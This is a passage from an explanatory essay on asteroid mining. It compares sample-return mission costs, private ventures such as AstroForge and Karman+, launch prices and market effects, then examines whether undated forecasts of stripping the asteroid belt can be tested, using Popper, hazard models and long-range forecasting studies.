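NASA (2024) reports that its OSIRIS-REx spacecraft delivered 121.6 grams of material from the asteroid Bennu in September 2023, the largest asteroid sample so far. Two earlier Japanese missions returned much less. OSIRIS-REx cost about $1.16 billion, or $9.5 million a gram.

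| Mission | Samples reached Earth | Mass returned | Approximate cost | Cost per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayabusa | 2010 | under 0.1 g | $300 million | over $3 billion |
| Hayabusa2 | 2020 | 5.4 g | $800 million | $148 million |
| OSIRIS-REx | 2023 | 121.6 g | $1.16 billion | $9.5 million |

The Japanese costs are rough, because published figures differ in what they include.

China's Tianwen-2 mission should be next. It touched down on the small near-Earth asteroid 2016 HO3 on 5 December 2026 and collected its first samples, according to Global Times' *China's Tianwen-2 probe successfully conducts first asteroid sampling operation* (2026). News' *China's Tianwen-2 probe collects samples in 1st asteroid sampling operation* (2026) reports that it will start back to Earth in April 2027 and deliver the samples by the end of that year.

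Tianwen-2 has already shown how hard prospecting is. Ground-based observers had estimated Kamo'oalewa's diameter at 40 to 100 metres, but the probe's pictures suggest about 20, according to International Business Times' *China's Tianwen-2 Probe Reaches Earth's Quasi-Moon Kamo'oalewa* (2026). A miner who relied on the older range would have found between 1/8 and 1/125 of the expected ore. A more recent estimate, from the James Webb Space Telescope, was close to the probe's figure.

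The cost per gram of the sample from the asteroid Bennu is a poor guide to what a mine would pay. Critics of asteroid mining often quote it, and at a congressional hearing in February 2025, a representative asked how much cheaper it would be to get 121 grams of the same minerals on Earth. NASA needed only 60 grams for its science. If OSIRIS-REx had collected exactly that, the same mission would have cost $19 million a gram, about twice the actual figure. The spacecraft spent almost two years studying Bennu and only a few seconds gathering material, so nearly all the money went on things that would cost about the same for a much larger load.

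A science mission also leaves out most of the work of mining. OSIRIS-REx did not dig, separate metal from rock or repair its own tools, and nobody has an established method of refining ore in almost no gravity. A mine could cost far less than $9.5 million a gram and still be far too expensive. At the 2016 platinum price of $37 a gram, a mission as expensive as OSIRIS-REx would have to sell 31 tonnes of platinum to recover its cost. Even if the ore were rich, with 150 grams of platinum per tonne, the mission would have to process about 209,000 tonnes of asteroid.

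### What private companies have achieved

Private companies have spent much less than the space agencies, but none has yet reached an asteroid. Planetary Resources announced its plans in 2012, with Google's chief executive among its investors, and hoped to have a propellant depot in space by 2020. It put two small test spacecraft into Earth orbit before it closed, and a blockchain company acquired its remaining assets. In 2013, Deep Space Industries planned to start mining within ten years, but it turned to selling thrusters, and another space company bought it in 2019.

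AstroForge, a Californian company founded in 2022, wants to mine platinum and related metals. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company could not activate the refinery on its first spacecraft, which went into Earth orbit in 2023. Its second, Odin, launched in February 2025 to fly past an asteroid about 100 metres wide. AstroForge lost Odin soon after launch, probably either because its solar panels did not open properly or because it tumbled and could not point its antennas at Earth.

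AstroForge's Odin spacecraft cost $3.5 million, according to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*. OSIRIS-REx cost more than 300 times as much. The lower cost is progress, because engineers learn faster when they can afford to fail. But Odin did not work, so its low cost is not yet evidence that asteroid mining would be cheap.

AstroForge's next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, weighs 200 kg and will cost about $10 million, according to Aerospace America (2026). It will try to photograph an asteroid and perhaps land on it. AstroForge planned to launch it in 2026 alongside IM-3, a lunar lander, but IM-3 is now due to launch in early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft* reports that the chief executive still hopes for mining missions before 2030. On its website,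 AstroForge advertises a projected profit margin of about 85% for asteroid metals, compared with 7% for mines on Earth, but it has not refined any asteroid metal.

Two other companies are more interested in selling to customers in space. Karman+ plans to dig up material "on the kilogram scale" in 2027 or later and expects to spend no more than $17 million. Even if it excavated only one kilogram, the cost would be $17,000 a gram, about 1/560 of the cost per gram for OSIRIS-REx. The comparison overstates Karman+'s advantage, because the company has not flown yet and would leave the material in space.

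TransAstra has tested a capture bag on the International Space Station and is studying how to move an asteroid of about 100 tons into an orbit near Earth. TransAstra (2026) estimates that about 260 small asteroids are within reach and together hold about a million tons of usable material. That would be an enormous supply for today's space industry, but it is less than a trillionth of the main belt's mass.

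### Launch prices

Launch has become much cheaper since the Space Shuttle. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that the Shuttle cost about $54,500 per kilogram carried to low Earth orbit, while SpaceX's advertised price for its Falcon 9 rocket was equivalent to $2,720 per kilogram. The Falcon 9 figure assumes a full load, which the rocket can carry only if SpaceX discards the booster. At the mid-2020s price of roughly $70 million, a flight that recovers the booster costs closer to $4,000 per kilogram.

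Prices have since stopped falling. Teun van den Dries, the head of Karman+, told The Space Review that SpaceX has raised its prices by 10% a year for a decade. The advertised price of a whole Falcon 9 rose more slowly, from $62 million in 2016 to about $70 million in 2024. SpaceX and others are developing fully reusable rockets, which could lower prices again.

Larger rockets have also put more asteroids within reach. Elvis estimated that Falcon Heavy, which first flew in 2018, would let miners reach about 45% of near-Earth asteroids, up from 3%.

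But even free launches would not make today's missions cheap. NASA paid about $184 million to launch OSIRIS-REx, and without that expense its sample would still have cost $8 million a gram. AstroForge argues in *We Built the Spacecraft* that cheap launch transformed business in low Earth orbit but that beyond it "the economics have barely moved". It blames the lack of any commercial reason to go there repeatedly.

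### Selling to Earth or selling in space

A miner who brings metal back to Earth has to compete with mines on Earth, so only very valuable metals are worth considering. Platinum is the usual choice. In one example, with platinum at $1,340 an ounce, an asteroid mine has to sell 173 tonnes to earn a 10% return and 1,703 tonnes to earn 50%. World supply in 2014 was about 160 tonnes, but the example assumes that the extra platinum would not lower the price.

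It certainly would. Forgan and Elvis (2011), in *Extrasolar Asteroid Mining as Forensic Evidence for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, use a simple rule in which the total value of a metal market grows with the square root of production. If production rises from Q₀ to Q, the price falls from p₀ to

**p = p₀·√(Q₀/Q)**

Ten times as much metal would therefore sell for about a third of the old price. If other mines kept producing 160 tonnes a year and the asteroid mine added 1,703 tonnes in one year, the price would fall to 29% of its original level. The miner would take in about $21 billion instead of $73 billion. Selling the metal over many years would reduce the price drop but delay the income, making it worth less to investors. Some mines on Earth would also close, which would support the price.

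*A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (Hein, Matheson and Fries, 2020) modelled the mining of platinum for Earth and water for use in space. It found that profit depends heavily on how much material each spacecraft can process, and that platinum would be difficult to sell at a profit.

Water costs almost nothing on Earth, but in orbit it is worth up to what a customer would pay to launch it. A miner covers the cost of a mission if

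**kilograms delivered per kilogram of spacecraft > K/L**

where K is the cost of the mission per kilogram of spacecraft and L is the price of sending a kilogram of water from Earth to the same place. DeepSpace-2 will cost about $50,000 per kilogram. If a mining spacecraft cost the same and L were $4,000, it would have to deliver at least 12.5 times its own mass in water over its working life.

Cheaper launch can make water mining harder. If launch fell to $400 a kilogram and the spacecraft's other costs stayed the same, K would fall only slightly, to about $46,000, and the miner would have to deliver some 116 times the spacecraft's mass. Water mining needs either spacecraft costs to fall faster than launch costs, or customers in places that are still expensive to reach from Earth. Van den Dries is counting on customers in high orbits, which SpaceX's Starship cannot reach without refuelling.

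Asteroid water has few buyers because most spacecraft do not use water, or the hydrogen and oxygen it contains, as propellant. Karman+ plans to be its own first customer by using the water in a tug that moves other companies' satellites.

### Will scarcity create the demand?

Forgan and Elvis accept that asteroid mining makes poor business sense in the short term, because Earth still has affordable supplies, the first missions would return little, and the investment would be huge. They cite an optimistic estimate of about $15 billion for commercial space enterprise in general. Private investors would also have to wait more than five years for any profit. Forgan and Elvis therefore expect that asteroid mining would need governments at the start, as the Panama Canal did, and think that rivalry between governments would help.

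They expect asteroid mining to become "an obvious choice" as resources on Earth dwindle and costs rise. After that, they think, cheaper metals and robots proven in mining would make other space projects less expensive, and those projects would in turn need more material. They extend the argument to any intelligent species that uses up its planet's resources fast enough and has the technology.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that rising costs on Earth will create demand for asteroids. When a shortage raises the price of a metal, people also have more reason to use something else, dig poorer ore and recycle, so mining asteroids has to be cheaper than all of these.

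Carmakers have switched between platinum and palladium in exhaust catalysts as prices changed, and battery-powered cars need no exhaust catalyst. Copper miners now work ore containing well under 1% copper, much poorer than the ore mined around 1900, but better machinery has prevented a lasting rise in copper's inflation-adjusted price. Recyclers supply roughly a fifth of the world's platinum. A tonne of ceramic from old catalytic converters can hold a kilogram or more of platinum-group metals, several times as much as a tonne of the rich asteroid ore in the example above.

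The history of metal prices does not rule out growing scarcity. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, and he lost because all five became cheaper after inflation. But researchers who later tested the same bet on other decades found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not.

Seabed mining is a better guide to how long a promising source can go unused. In 1978 a group of companies raised hundreds of tonnes of metal-rich nodules from about five kilometres down in the Pacific. By 2025 nobody had begun commercial production, although the nodules are far easier to reach than any asteroid.

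Scarcity on Earth could still make a few asteroid mines profitable eventually, but it would not lead to stripping. Miners would need about 1.1 million tonnes of rock a year to match the whole platinum supply of 2014, if each tonne contained 150 grams of platinum. If the entire main belt were that rich, it would last more than two trillion years at that rate.

Bulk metals are no better a reason to mine asteroids. Forgan and Elvis consider iron and nickel likely targets because most of a rocky planet's supply sinks into its core, out of reach. But Earth's crust is about 5% iron and contains more iron than the asteroid belt. Only customers in space would need enough material to use up the belt, and their demand would depend on the size of the population or industry there, not on scarcity on Earth.

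### Do present costs matter over a million years?

Defenders of the long-range forecast reply that today's prices are irrelevant. In the 1850s aluminium cost more than silver, and within half a century a new process made it a cheap industrial metal. If the cost of asteroid material fell by only 1% a year, it would fall about 23,000-fold in a thousand years.

The cost could fall far below millions of dollars per kilogram before energy became the limit. Refining a kilogram of rock from Ceres and sending it towards Earth's orbit would take about 22 megajoules, based on the earlier figures for dismantling dwarf planets. That is about 6 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 30 cents at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The real cost would be higher, because machines waste energy and wear out.

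Critics answer that if no cost could count against the forecast, it is no longer tied to observation. They also reasonably object that anyone who treats the fall in launch prices as a sign that stripping is coming should treat twenty years of stagnation as a sign that it may not be.

The current cost of reaching asteroids is good evidence against profitable mining in the next few years, but very weak evidence about the year 500,000. The trend in costs is more informative if there is a reason to think it will continue.

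### What an experience curve can predict

The usual tool for projecting costs is the experience curve, which relates the cost of a product to how much of it an industry has made so far. The American engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. If the first unit costs C₁, then unit number x costs

**C(x) = C₁·x^(−b)**

where b measures how quickly the industry learns. Each doubling of total output cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), which economists call the learning rate. For solar panels it has been about 20% for decades.

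Suppose Karman+ excavates its first kilogram for $17 million and the cost then follows such a curve. The table shows how much material the industry would have to excavate before the cost fell to $1,000 a kilogram, and then to $1.

| Learning rate | Total output before $1,000 per kg | Total output before $1 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 times the mass of Earth | more than the mass of the Milky Way |
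| 20% | 14 billion tonnes | 12 times the mass of the main belt |
| 30% | 170,000 tonnes | 110 billion tonnes |

If asteroid mining had the same learning rate as solar panel manufacturing, miners would run out of asteroids before the price fell to a dollar. At a learning rate of 30%, the price would reach a dollar after they had excavated about as much material as people now extract on Earth in a year.

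The table shows how sensitive the method is to the cost of the first kilogram. At a 20% learning rate, a tenfold error in that cost changes the output needed by a factor of more than a thousand. The table is not a forecast, because much of the saving would come from larger equipment, or from improvements in rockets and robots that other industries pay for. For example, a $1 billion mission that retrieved a 100-tonne asteroid would bring the cost down to $10,000 a kilogram at once, without any learning.

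Costs also do not always fall with experience. Reactors in the United States and France became more expensive as builders completed more of them. Jones found that the average price of reaching orbit stayed close to $18,500 a kilogram from 1970 to 2000, despite thousands of launches. It fell when SpaceX entered the market with cheaper rockets, which it later began to reuse. The price has recently risen, and extrapolating from the years before each change would have predicted neither the fall nor the rise.

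Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, measured how far such forecasts go wrong by testing them on past data for about fifty technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random yearly jumps. In the simplest version, the typical error in that logarithm is

**error = s·√(τ + τ²/m)**

where s is the typical size of a yearly jump, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data. With jumps of about 10% and 50 years of data, a forecast 50 years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7. A forecast a thousand years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of two million.

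The error from misjudging the trend, the second term in the formula, becomes the larger one once the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. Fifty years of prices can therefore support a useful forecast for the next few decades. Asteroid mining has no prices yet, and the costs of the three sample missions are not a substitute, because each mission had a different scientific purpose.

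### Progress that people could measure

Better evidence could come from the steps between collecting a sample from an asteroid and stripping the whole belt. We can measure several of these steps now, or will be able to once someone runs a machine at an asteroid.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | What stripping would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilogram processed in space | no operating mine; Karman+ hopes to excavate a kilogram or more for at most $17 million | a few dollars or less |
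| Asteroid material delivered per kilogram launched from Earth | about 0.00006 kg (OSIRIS-REx) | thousands of kilograms or more |
| Share of its own parts, by mass, that a factory in space can make | no such factory; an estimated 70% in one spacecraft design | very close to 100% |

Cost per kilogram is the easiest of these to misread. A company could report a low figure for collecting loose gravel, even if separating the metal would cost many times more, so the measure should count only material a customer could use. It should also include the cost of failed missions. If AstroForge succeeds with DeepSpace-2, its cost of reaching an asteroid should include the $3.5 million it lost on Odin.

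The ratio of mass delivered to mass launched is harder to manipulate, because it does not depend on accounting or subsidies. OSIRIS-REx weighed about 2,100 kg at launch, about 17,000 times as much as the sample it returned. Until a mission's ratio exceeds one, customers could get more material into space by launching it directly. A ratio above one would still not guarantee a profit, as the calculation for water shows.

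The share of parts made in space matters most for stripping, because importing even a small share of the parts would add up to an enormous mass. If a factory makes 70% of its own mass, each tonne from Earth supports 3.3 tonnes of machinery. At 99% it supports 100 tonnes, and at 99.99% it supports 10,000. With launch at $4,000 a kilogram, the imported parts would add $1,200 in launch costs to each kilogram of machinery at 70%, $40 at 99%, and 40 cents at 99.99%. Engineers could start measuring this share on Earth by supplying a factory with imitation asteroid rock and electricity, then weighing the parts it still needed from outside.

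## Can a forecast without a deadline be tested?

Measurements like these could show whether asteroid mining is progressing, but no result would refute the claim that someone will eventually strip the belt. A defender can say it is still too early, however long costs stay high.

### Popper on prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), a reprint of passages from his best-known book, describes the test. A scientist uses the theory and other accepted statements to deduce specific predictions, then compares them with what happens. A failed prediction refutes the theory, but a successful one means only that the theory has passed for the time being.

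The forecast "Someone will dismantle Ceres one day" does not fit this procedure. A single observation could confirm it, but no amount of waiting could refute it, because the dismantling might still lie ahead. Claims that something exists somewhere have the same weakness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper*, Popper refused to treat verifiability as the mark of science partly because doing so would make "unicorns exist" a scientific statement. Finding one unicorn would verify that statement, but no finite search could refute it.

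The opposite claim, that nobody will ever dismantle Ceres, can be refuted but never confirmed. It is the more scientific of the two by Popper's standard, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true, because the standard only concerns whether a claim can be tested.

Strictly speaking, the forecast has a deadline. The Sun will leave its present stable phase in about five billion years, and human extinction would refute any forecast about what humans will do. But neither event provides a practical test, because the Sun's change is too far off for anyone alive today to see and extinction would leave nobody to record the result.

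Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, made a similar complaint about Marxist theories of history, which he thought could explain whatever happened. But Marx did make some claims specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, he expected the change from capitalism to socialism to be far less drawn-out and violent than the industrial revolution, and Popper thought few Marxists would still call that prediction a success. If a forecast of asteroid stripping names no date or intermediate steps, critics have nothing comparable to check.

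Popper accepted some long-range predictions, such as those of eclipses. In a lecture reprinted in the same book, he explained that most scientific predictions are conditional, such as the prediction that water will boil if someone heats it enough. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* contrasts this form, "if you want A, do B", with the prophet's "A will happen". A scientist can turn a conditional prediction into a prophecy by adding that the condition will be met. Popper argued that over long periods this works only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, which the Solar System nearly is and human society is not.

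The 495-year schedule for the main belt is a conditional prediction, because it assumes a starting rate of extraction and steady growth of 3.5% a year. The claim that people *will* use up the belt is a prophecy, because it also asserts that growth will continue for centuries.

### Testable premises and untestable conclusions

Defenders of the forecast can fairly reply to Popper that an untestable conclusion may follow from testable premises. For example, half of any lump of uranium-238 will decay in about 4.5 billion years. Nobody will watch that happen, but physicists can count the decays in a sample today and have strong evidence that the decay rate per atom does not change.

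The reply works for uranium because uranium decays at a constant rate. Rates in an economy change, so each argument for stripping has one part that people can test now and another that assumes the present pattern will last.

The growth argument makes a testable claim that people will keep extracting more material. UNEP's figures support this claim so far, showing that extraction has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since 1970. If extraction peaked and then fell while the world economy kept growing, the argument would be much weaker. But the 54 years of data cover only about a ninth of the 495-year schedule.

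Economists can test parts of the patience argument, such as whether patient people save more, have more children and pass their patience on. They could also compare old endowments with ordinary investment funds to see whether institutions with long horizons gain a larger share of wealth. It is much harder to test what an actor with a thousand-year horizon would want, because no such actor exists to study.

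The competition argument assumes that anyone who spares a resource loses it to a rival. Antarctica is a possible counterexample. A protocol to the Antarctic Treaty has banned mining there since 1998, and no country has opened a mine. This is only weak evidence that restraint can last, because mining there would probably lose money anyway. The evidence would be much stronger if somebody found a deposit worth mining and the ban held. Countries can ask for a review of the ban from 2048, so a better test may come within a few decades.

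An argument that needs several premises is also less certain than any one of them. If it needs four, each with an independent 80% chance of holding for as long as necessary, the chance that all four hold is 41%. Proponents can answer that they have several arguments, and that competition might lead to stripping even if ordinary growth stopped. That reply works if the arguments do not all depend on the same doubtful premise, such as continued demand for more matter.

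### "Given enough time, it must happen"

Many people find undated forecasts convincing because anything possible seems bound to happen eventually. Whether it is depends on the hazard, the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. (Popper denied that evidence could ever make a theory probable, but few forecasters follow him on this.) If the hazard is h per century, the chance that the event happens within n centuries is

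**chance = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ**

With a hazard of 1% a century, the chance that the event has happened is 63% after 100 centuries and 99.996% after 1,000. Over a million years, a hazard of 1 in 14,000 per century gives an even chance. So the intuition is correct if the hazard stays constant and nothing else can intervene.

Foreclosure can intervene. Suppose that in each century there is a chance p that somebody strips the belt and a chance q that something forecloses it for ever. The belt is stripped in the first century with probability p, in the second with probability p(1 − p − q), and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives

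**eventual chance = p/(p + q)**

When p and q are equal, the eventual chance is 50%, however long anyone waits.

| Chance of stripping per century | Chance of foreclosure per century | Stripped within 100 centuries | Within 1,000 centuries | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 19% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.6% | 1% | 1% |

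The 19% is the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from an informal survey of 19 participants at a 2008 workshop on catastrophic risks. The philosopher Tarsney cites it in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* along with other estimates, most of which imply a risk of at least 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century.

Only the ratio of p to q affects the eventual chance. If both were a thousand times smaller, the outcome would take a thousand times longer to settle but would be just as uncertain. The phrase "given enough time" applies equally to extinction, so it can't prove that humans must strip the asteroids before they die out.

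Defenders can reply that the danger of foreclosure may be temporary. If the chance of extinction were 19% this century and zero afterwards, and the chance of stripping stayed at 1% a century, the eventual chance of stripping would be 81% instead of 5%. Tarsney considers it plausible but highly speculative that humanity is passing through such a dangerous period. He notes that most of the risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new risks may replace them.

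Defenders have a stronger argument about bans. A ban that later generations can repeal postpones stripping without foreclosing it. People could decide to mine an intact asteroid in any century, but they could hardly reassemble a stripped one. Even extinction might not protect Ceres permanently. Tarsney allows that another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, and thinks it safe to assume that this happens at most about once in a million years. Earth could remain habitable for another 500 million years, so there might be time for a successor, though the true rate could be far below his upper limit.

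The hazard of stripping might also fall. If it starts at 1% a century and halves every century, the total chance of stripping never exceeds 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). The belt would then have a 98% chance of surviving for ever, even with no risk of foreclosure. If the hazard falls more slowly, to 1/2% in the second century, 1/3% in the third, 1/4% in the fourth and so on, the total chance does approach 100%. But it is only 9% after a million years and does not reach 50% for more than 10³¹ years, long after the last stars die, which Tarsney puts at about 10¹⁴ years.

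A forecaster should lower his estimate of the hazard as time passes without stripping. Suppose he thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1% a century or zero, because advanced civilisations never want that much material. After 100 centuries without stripping, he should raise the chance that the hazard is zero from 50% to 73%. A finite wait can therefore count against an undated forecast, provided that the forecaster commits to a hazard. But the evidence builds up very slowly. Twenty years without stripping should raise the chance that the hazard is zero only from 50% to 50.05%.

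Stripping is inevitable only if nothing can permanently prevent it, its chance per century does not shrink too quickly, and there is enough time before the Sun changes. Even a 99% chance that stripping eventually happens requires its chance per century to be 99 times the chance that something permanently prevents it. If the chance of prevention is 0.1% a century, the chance of stripping must be nearly 10% a century. The growth argument could justify a chance that high if it is right that demand would exhaust the asteroid belt in about five centuries. An argument that stripping is merely possible gives no reason to expect so high a chance.

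### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Somebody has to judge the values of p and q, and there is little evidence about how well people judge such things. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and had since come due. His main finding was that we can learn very little from them.

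Many past forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't state how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370. But forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and reviewers usually had no simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the best-known forecasting exercises had ever gone back to check the results.

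Without a good comparison, even discouraging results are hard to interpret. A 2013 review of technology forecasts concluded that long-term ones did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by its model of how well random guesses would do. He commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but it was hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored 5-, 10- and 25-year predictions made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Over 25 years, the event happened in 12% of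 the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other well-educated forecasters 0.057. The specialists also did better than they would have by always forecasting the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no real difference. Errors grew with time on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders.

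The study shows that some forecasts 25 years ahead are better than guesswork. But the samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and have some history to learn from. Nobody has stripped an asteroid, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from.

Their questions about nuclear war are a closer parallel, because there has been none since 1945. In 1997 the specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had, the others would have scored better. A good score on an event that has not happened may show only that the forecaster gave it a low probability. Both groups gave about 40% for the full century, and nobody can score that answer until 2097.

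The forecasters also made mistakes in estimating how risk accumulates over time. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century, but some people add the yearly figures and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. The forecasters' answers were closer to the correct formula than to addition. But most who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. This gives some support to the view that people underestimate what can happen over thousands of years.

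Careful forecasters can disagree widely. In a tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists debated threats to humanity with generalists who had excellent short-range forecasting records. The median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median generalist gave it 1%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. If the chance of foreclosure stayed at those levels every century and stripping had a 1% chance per century, the eventual chance of stripping would be 14% using the specialists' figure and 50% using the generalists'. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, argues that the tournament's long-range answers are more like opinion polls than forecasts.

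The longest forecasts scored in these studies cover 25 years, which is about a twentieth of the 495-year schedule and 1/40,000 of a million years. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Forecasts of asteroid stripping therefore have no measured track record.

### Predicting the far future and acting on it

Tarsney mainly asks whether people today can predictably improve the far future. He calls doubt about this the epistemic challenge to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He points out that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, and that small differences can have large effects in complex systems. He also finds few historical examples of people successfully predicting events centuries ahead, though founders of family fortunes may be an exception.

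Predicting a broad trend may be easier than predicting how one action will affect it. Tarsney accepts that we might foresee some general trends over more than a thousand years, such as the spread of civilisation through space, but not the particular events along the way. Some details of the distant future are easy to predict. For example, an object placed in a stable orbit around the Sun will probably still be there in a million years. Anything that people might decide to change is harder to predict.

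To measure how quickly influence fades, he supposes that each year there is a chance r that some event wipes out the effect of an action. The effect then survives for t years with probability

**e^(−rt)**

Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. On deliberately cautious assumptions, preventing extinction does more good if r is below about 0.0135% a year and humans settle other stars. If they stay near the Sun, the threshold for r is about 11,000 times lower. Much of the case for preventing extinction thus depends on space settlement, which the model assumes. Tarsney calls settlement a good bet if humans survive long enough, but he considers guesses about the motives of people in the far future speculative.

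The same formula applies to any limit adopted now to protect the asteroids. If Elvis and Milligan's one-eighth limit had a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it would have a 2% chance of surviving the roughly 400 years before it stopped any mining. At 0.1% a year, it would have a 67% chance. Even if stripping is likely, people today may have no reliable way to prevent it.

Forecasters have little reason to be careful over such periods. Hanson observes in *Long Views Are Coming* that a failed five-year plan may ruin its author's career, whereas someone can build a comfortable career on a fifty-year plan before it fails. He suggests prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, but says people have little experience with long-term ones. One obstacle is discounting: at 3% a year, a contract that pays a million dollars in 500 years is worth about 38 cents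 today, so nobody would try very hard to price it correctly. The market could instead hold each stake in an investment fund and give the winner whatever it had grown to, but the fund and the market would have to last for 500 years.

*A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar* raises a related worry that government officials pursuing goals nobody can verify for generations would have to rely on measurable substitutes, and would gradually serve those instead. It recommends projects that produce evidence within years or decades, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. This policy advice also suits forecasters.

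### Three forecasts that could fail

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave examples of both kinds of forecast after a talk reported by the Long Now Foundation (2015). Asked about the next ten years, he gave a probability of 0.7 that American national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. For the longer term, he joked that people in 2515 would regard today's political debate with roughly the contempt we feel for the Salem witch trials. Anyone with access to the intelligence estimates could have scored the ten-year forecast in 2025, but most of the estimates are secret, so even a precise forecast can be hard for the public to check.

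A useful forecast about asteroids would state an event, a date, a probability and any conditions, and rely on information likely to be public. The probabilities below are illustrations, and proponents should replace them with their own.

| Argument tested | Condition | Forecast | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | the world economy is larger in 2060 than in 2024, after inflation | people extract more than 150 billion tonnes of material in 2060 (80%) | they extract 150 billion tonnes or less |
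| Machines | by 2050, at least five spacecraft have tried to extract asteroid material for a customer | by 2060, at least one has delivered more usable material than its own mass at launch (70%) | none has |
| Competition | by 2100, organisations from at least two countries are mining asteroids for profit | in 2125, no treaty that limits total extraction binds all of them (90%) | such a treaty is in force and the miners obey it |

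The growth forecast of 150 billion tonnes requires growth of only a little under 1% a year. At that rate, the belt would last more than 1,600 years from the usual starting point. If the total fell below the 2024 figure of 106.6 billion tonnes while the world grew richer, the growth argument would be seriously weakened. The machine forecast uses the ratio of mass delivered to mass launched, one of the intermediate measures of progress.

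A proponent could also use conditions to avoid being tested. If only two spacecraft try to extract material by 2050, the machine forecast is void, and he could keep issuing void forecasts indefinitely. He should therefore also state how likely he thinks the condition is. If he gives only a 5% chance to commercial mining by two countries before 2100, we learn very little about what will happen to the asteroids from his confidence about treaties in 2125.

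A failed forecast counts against an argument only if the argument's supporters thought success was more likely than their critics did. Suppose a proponent gives the machine forecast a 70% chance of success, a sceptic gives it 20%, and an observer starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. The observer should lower the probability that the proponent is right to 27% if the forecast fails, and raise it to 78% if it succeeds. If both had given the forecast 20%, the observer should stay at 50% whatever the result.

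The same test applies to the objection from near-term costs. Today's costs and failures count against people who expected early success, such as the founders of Planetary Resources. They hardly count against someone who always expected the work to take centuries, because he too would have predicted high costs in 2026. But a critic who suspects that his forecast is empty can fairly ask him what result in the next fifty years would surprise him. If he cannot name one, he has no grounds for saying that events so far support his view.

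According to Tetlock and colleagues, sceptics of long-range forecasting can dismiss any success as luck, just as believers can blame any failure on a badly designed test. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on questions in advance, state how far each possible result would change their minds, and let others keep score. In the asteroid debate, proponents and critics would have to agree on the wording of forecasts like these before anyone knew the results. Neither side would get an answer before 2060 unless astronomers found a civilisation that had begun stripping asteroids long ago.

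## Would astronomers see it if other civilisations had done it?

Astronomers could test the prediction without waiting a million years to see whether humans strip the asteroid belt, because older civilisations may already have had time to strip their own planetary systems. Forgan and Elvis cite an estimate that the typical Earth-like planet is about a billion years older than Earth. If technological species evolved on some of those planets, astronomers could check the forecast about civilisations in general by looking for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology beyond Earth. This test works only if such civilisations existed and stripping leaves something visible.

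### Three signs of mining around another star

Telescopes cannot pick out single asteroids around other stars, but they can detect a debris disc, the cloud of rock, ice and dust that remains after planets form. The dust absorbs starlight and gives off infrared light. Forgan and Elvis asked how large-scale mining would change such a disc, using the disc around the star Vega as their model.

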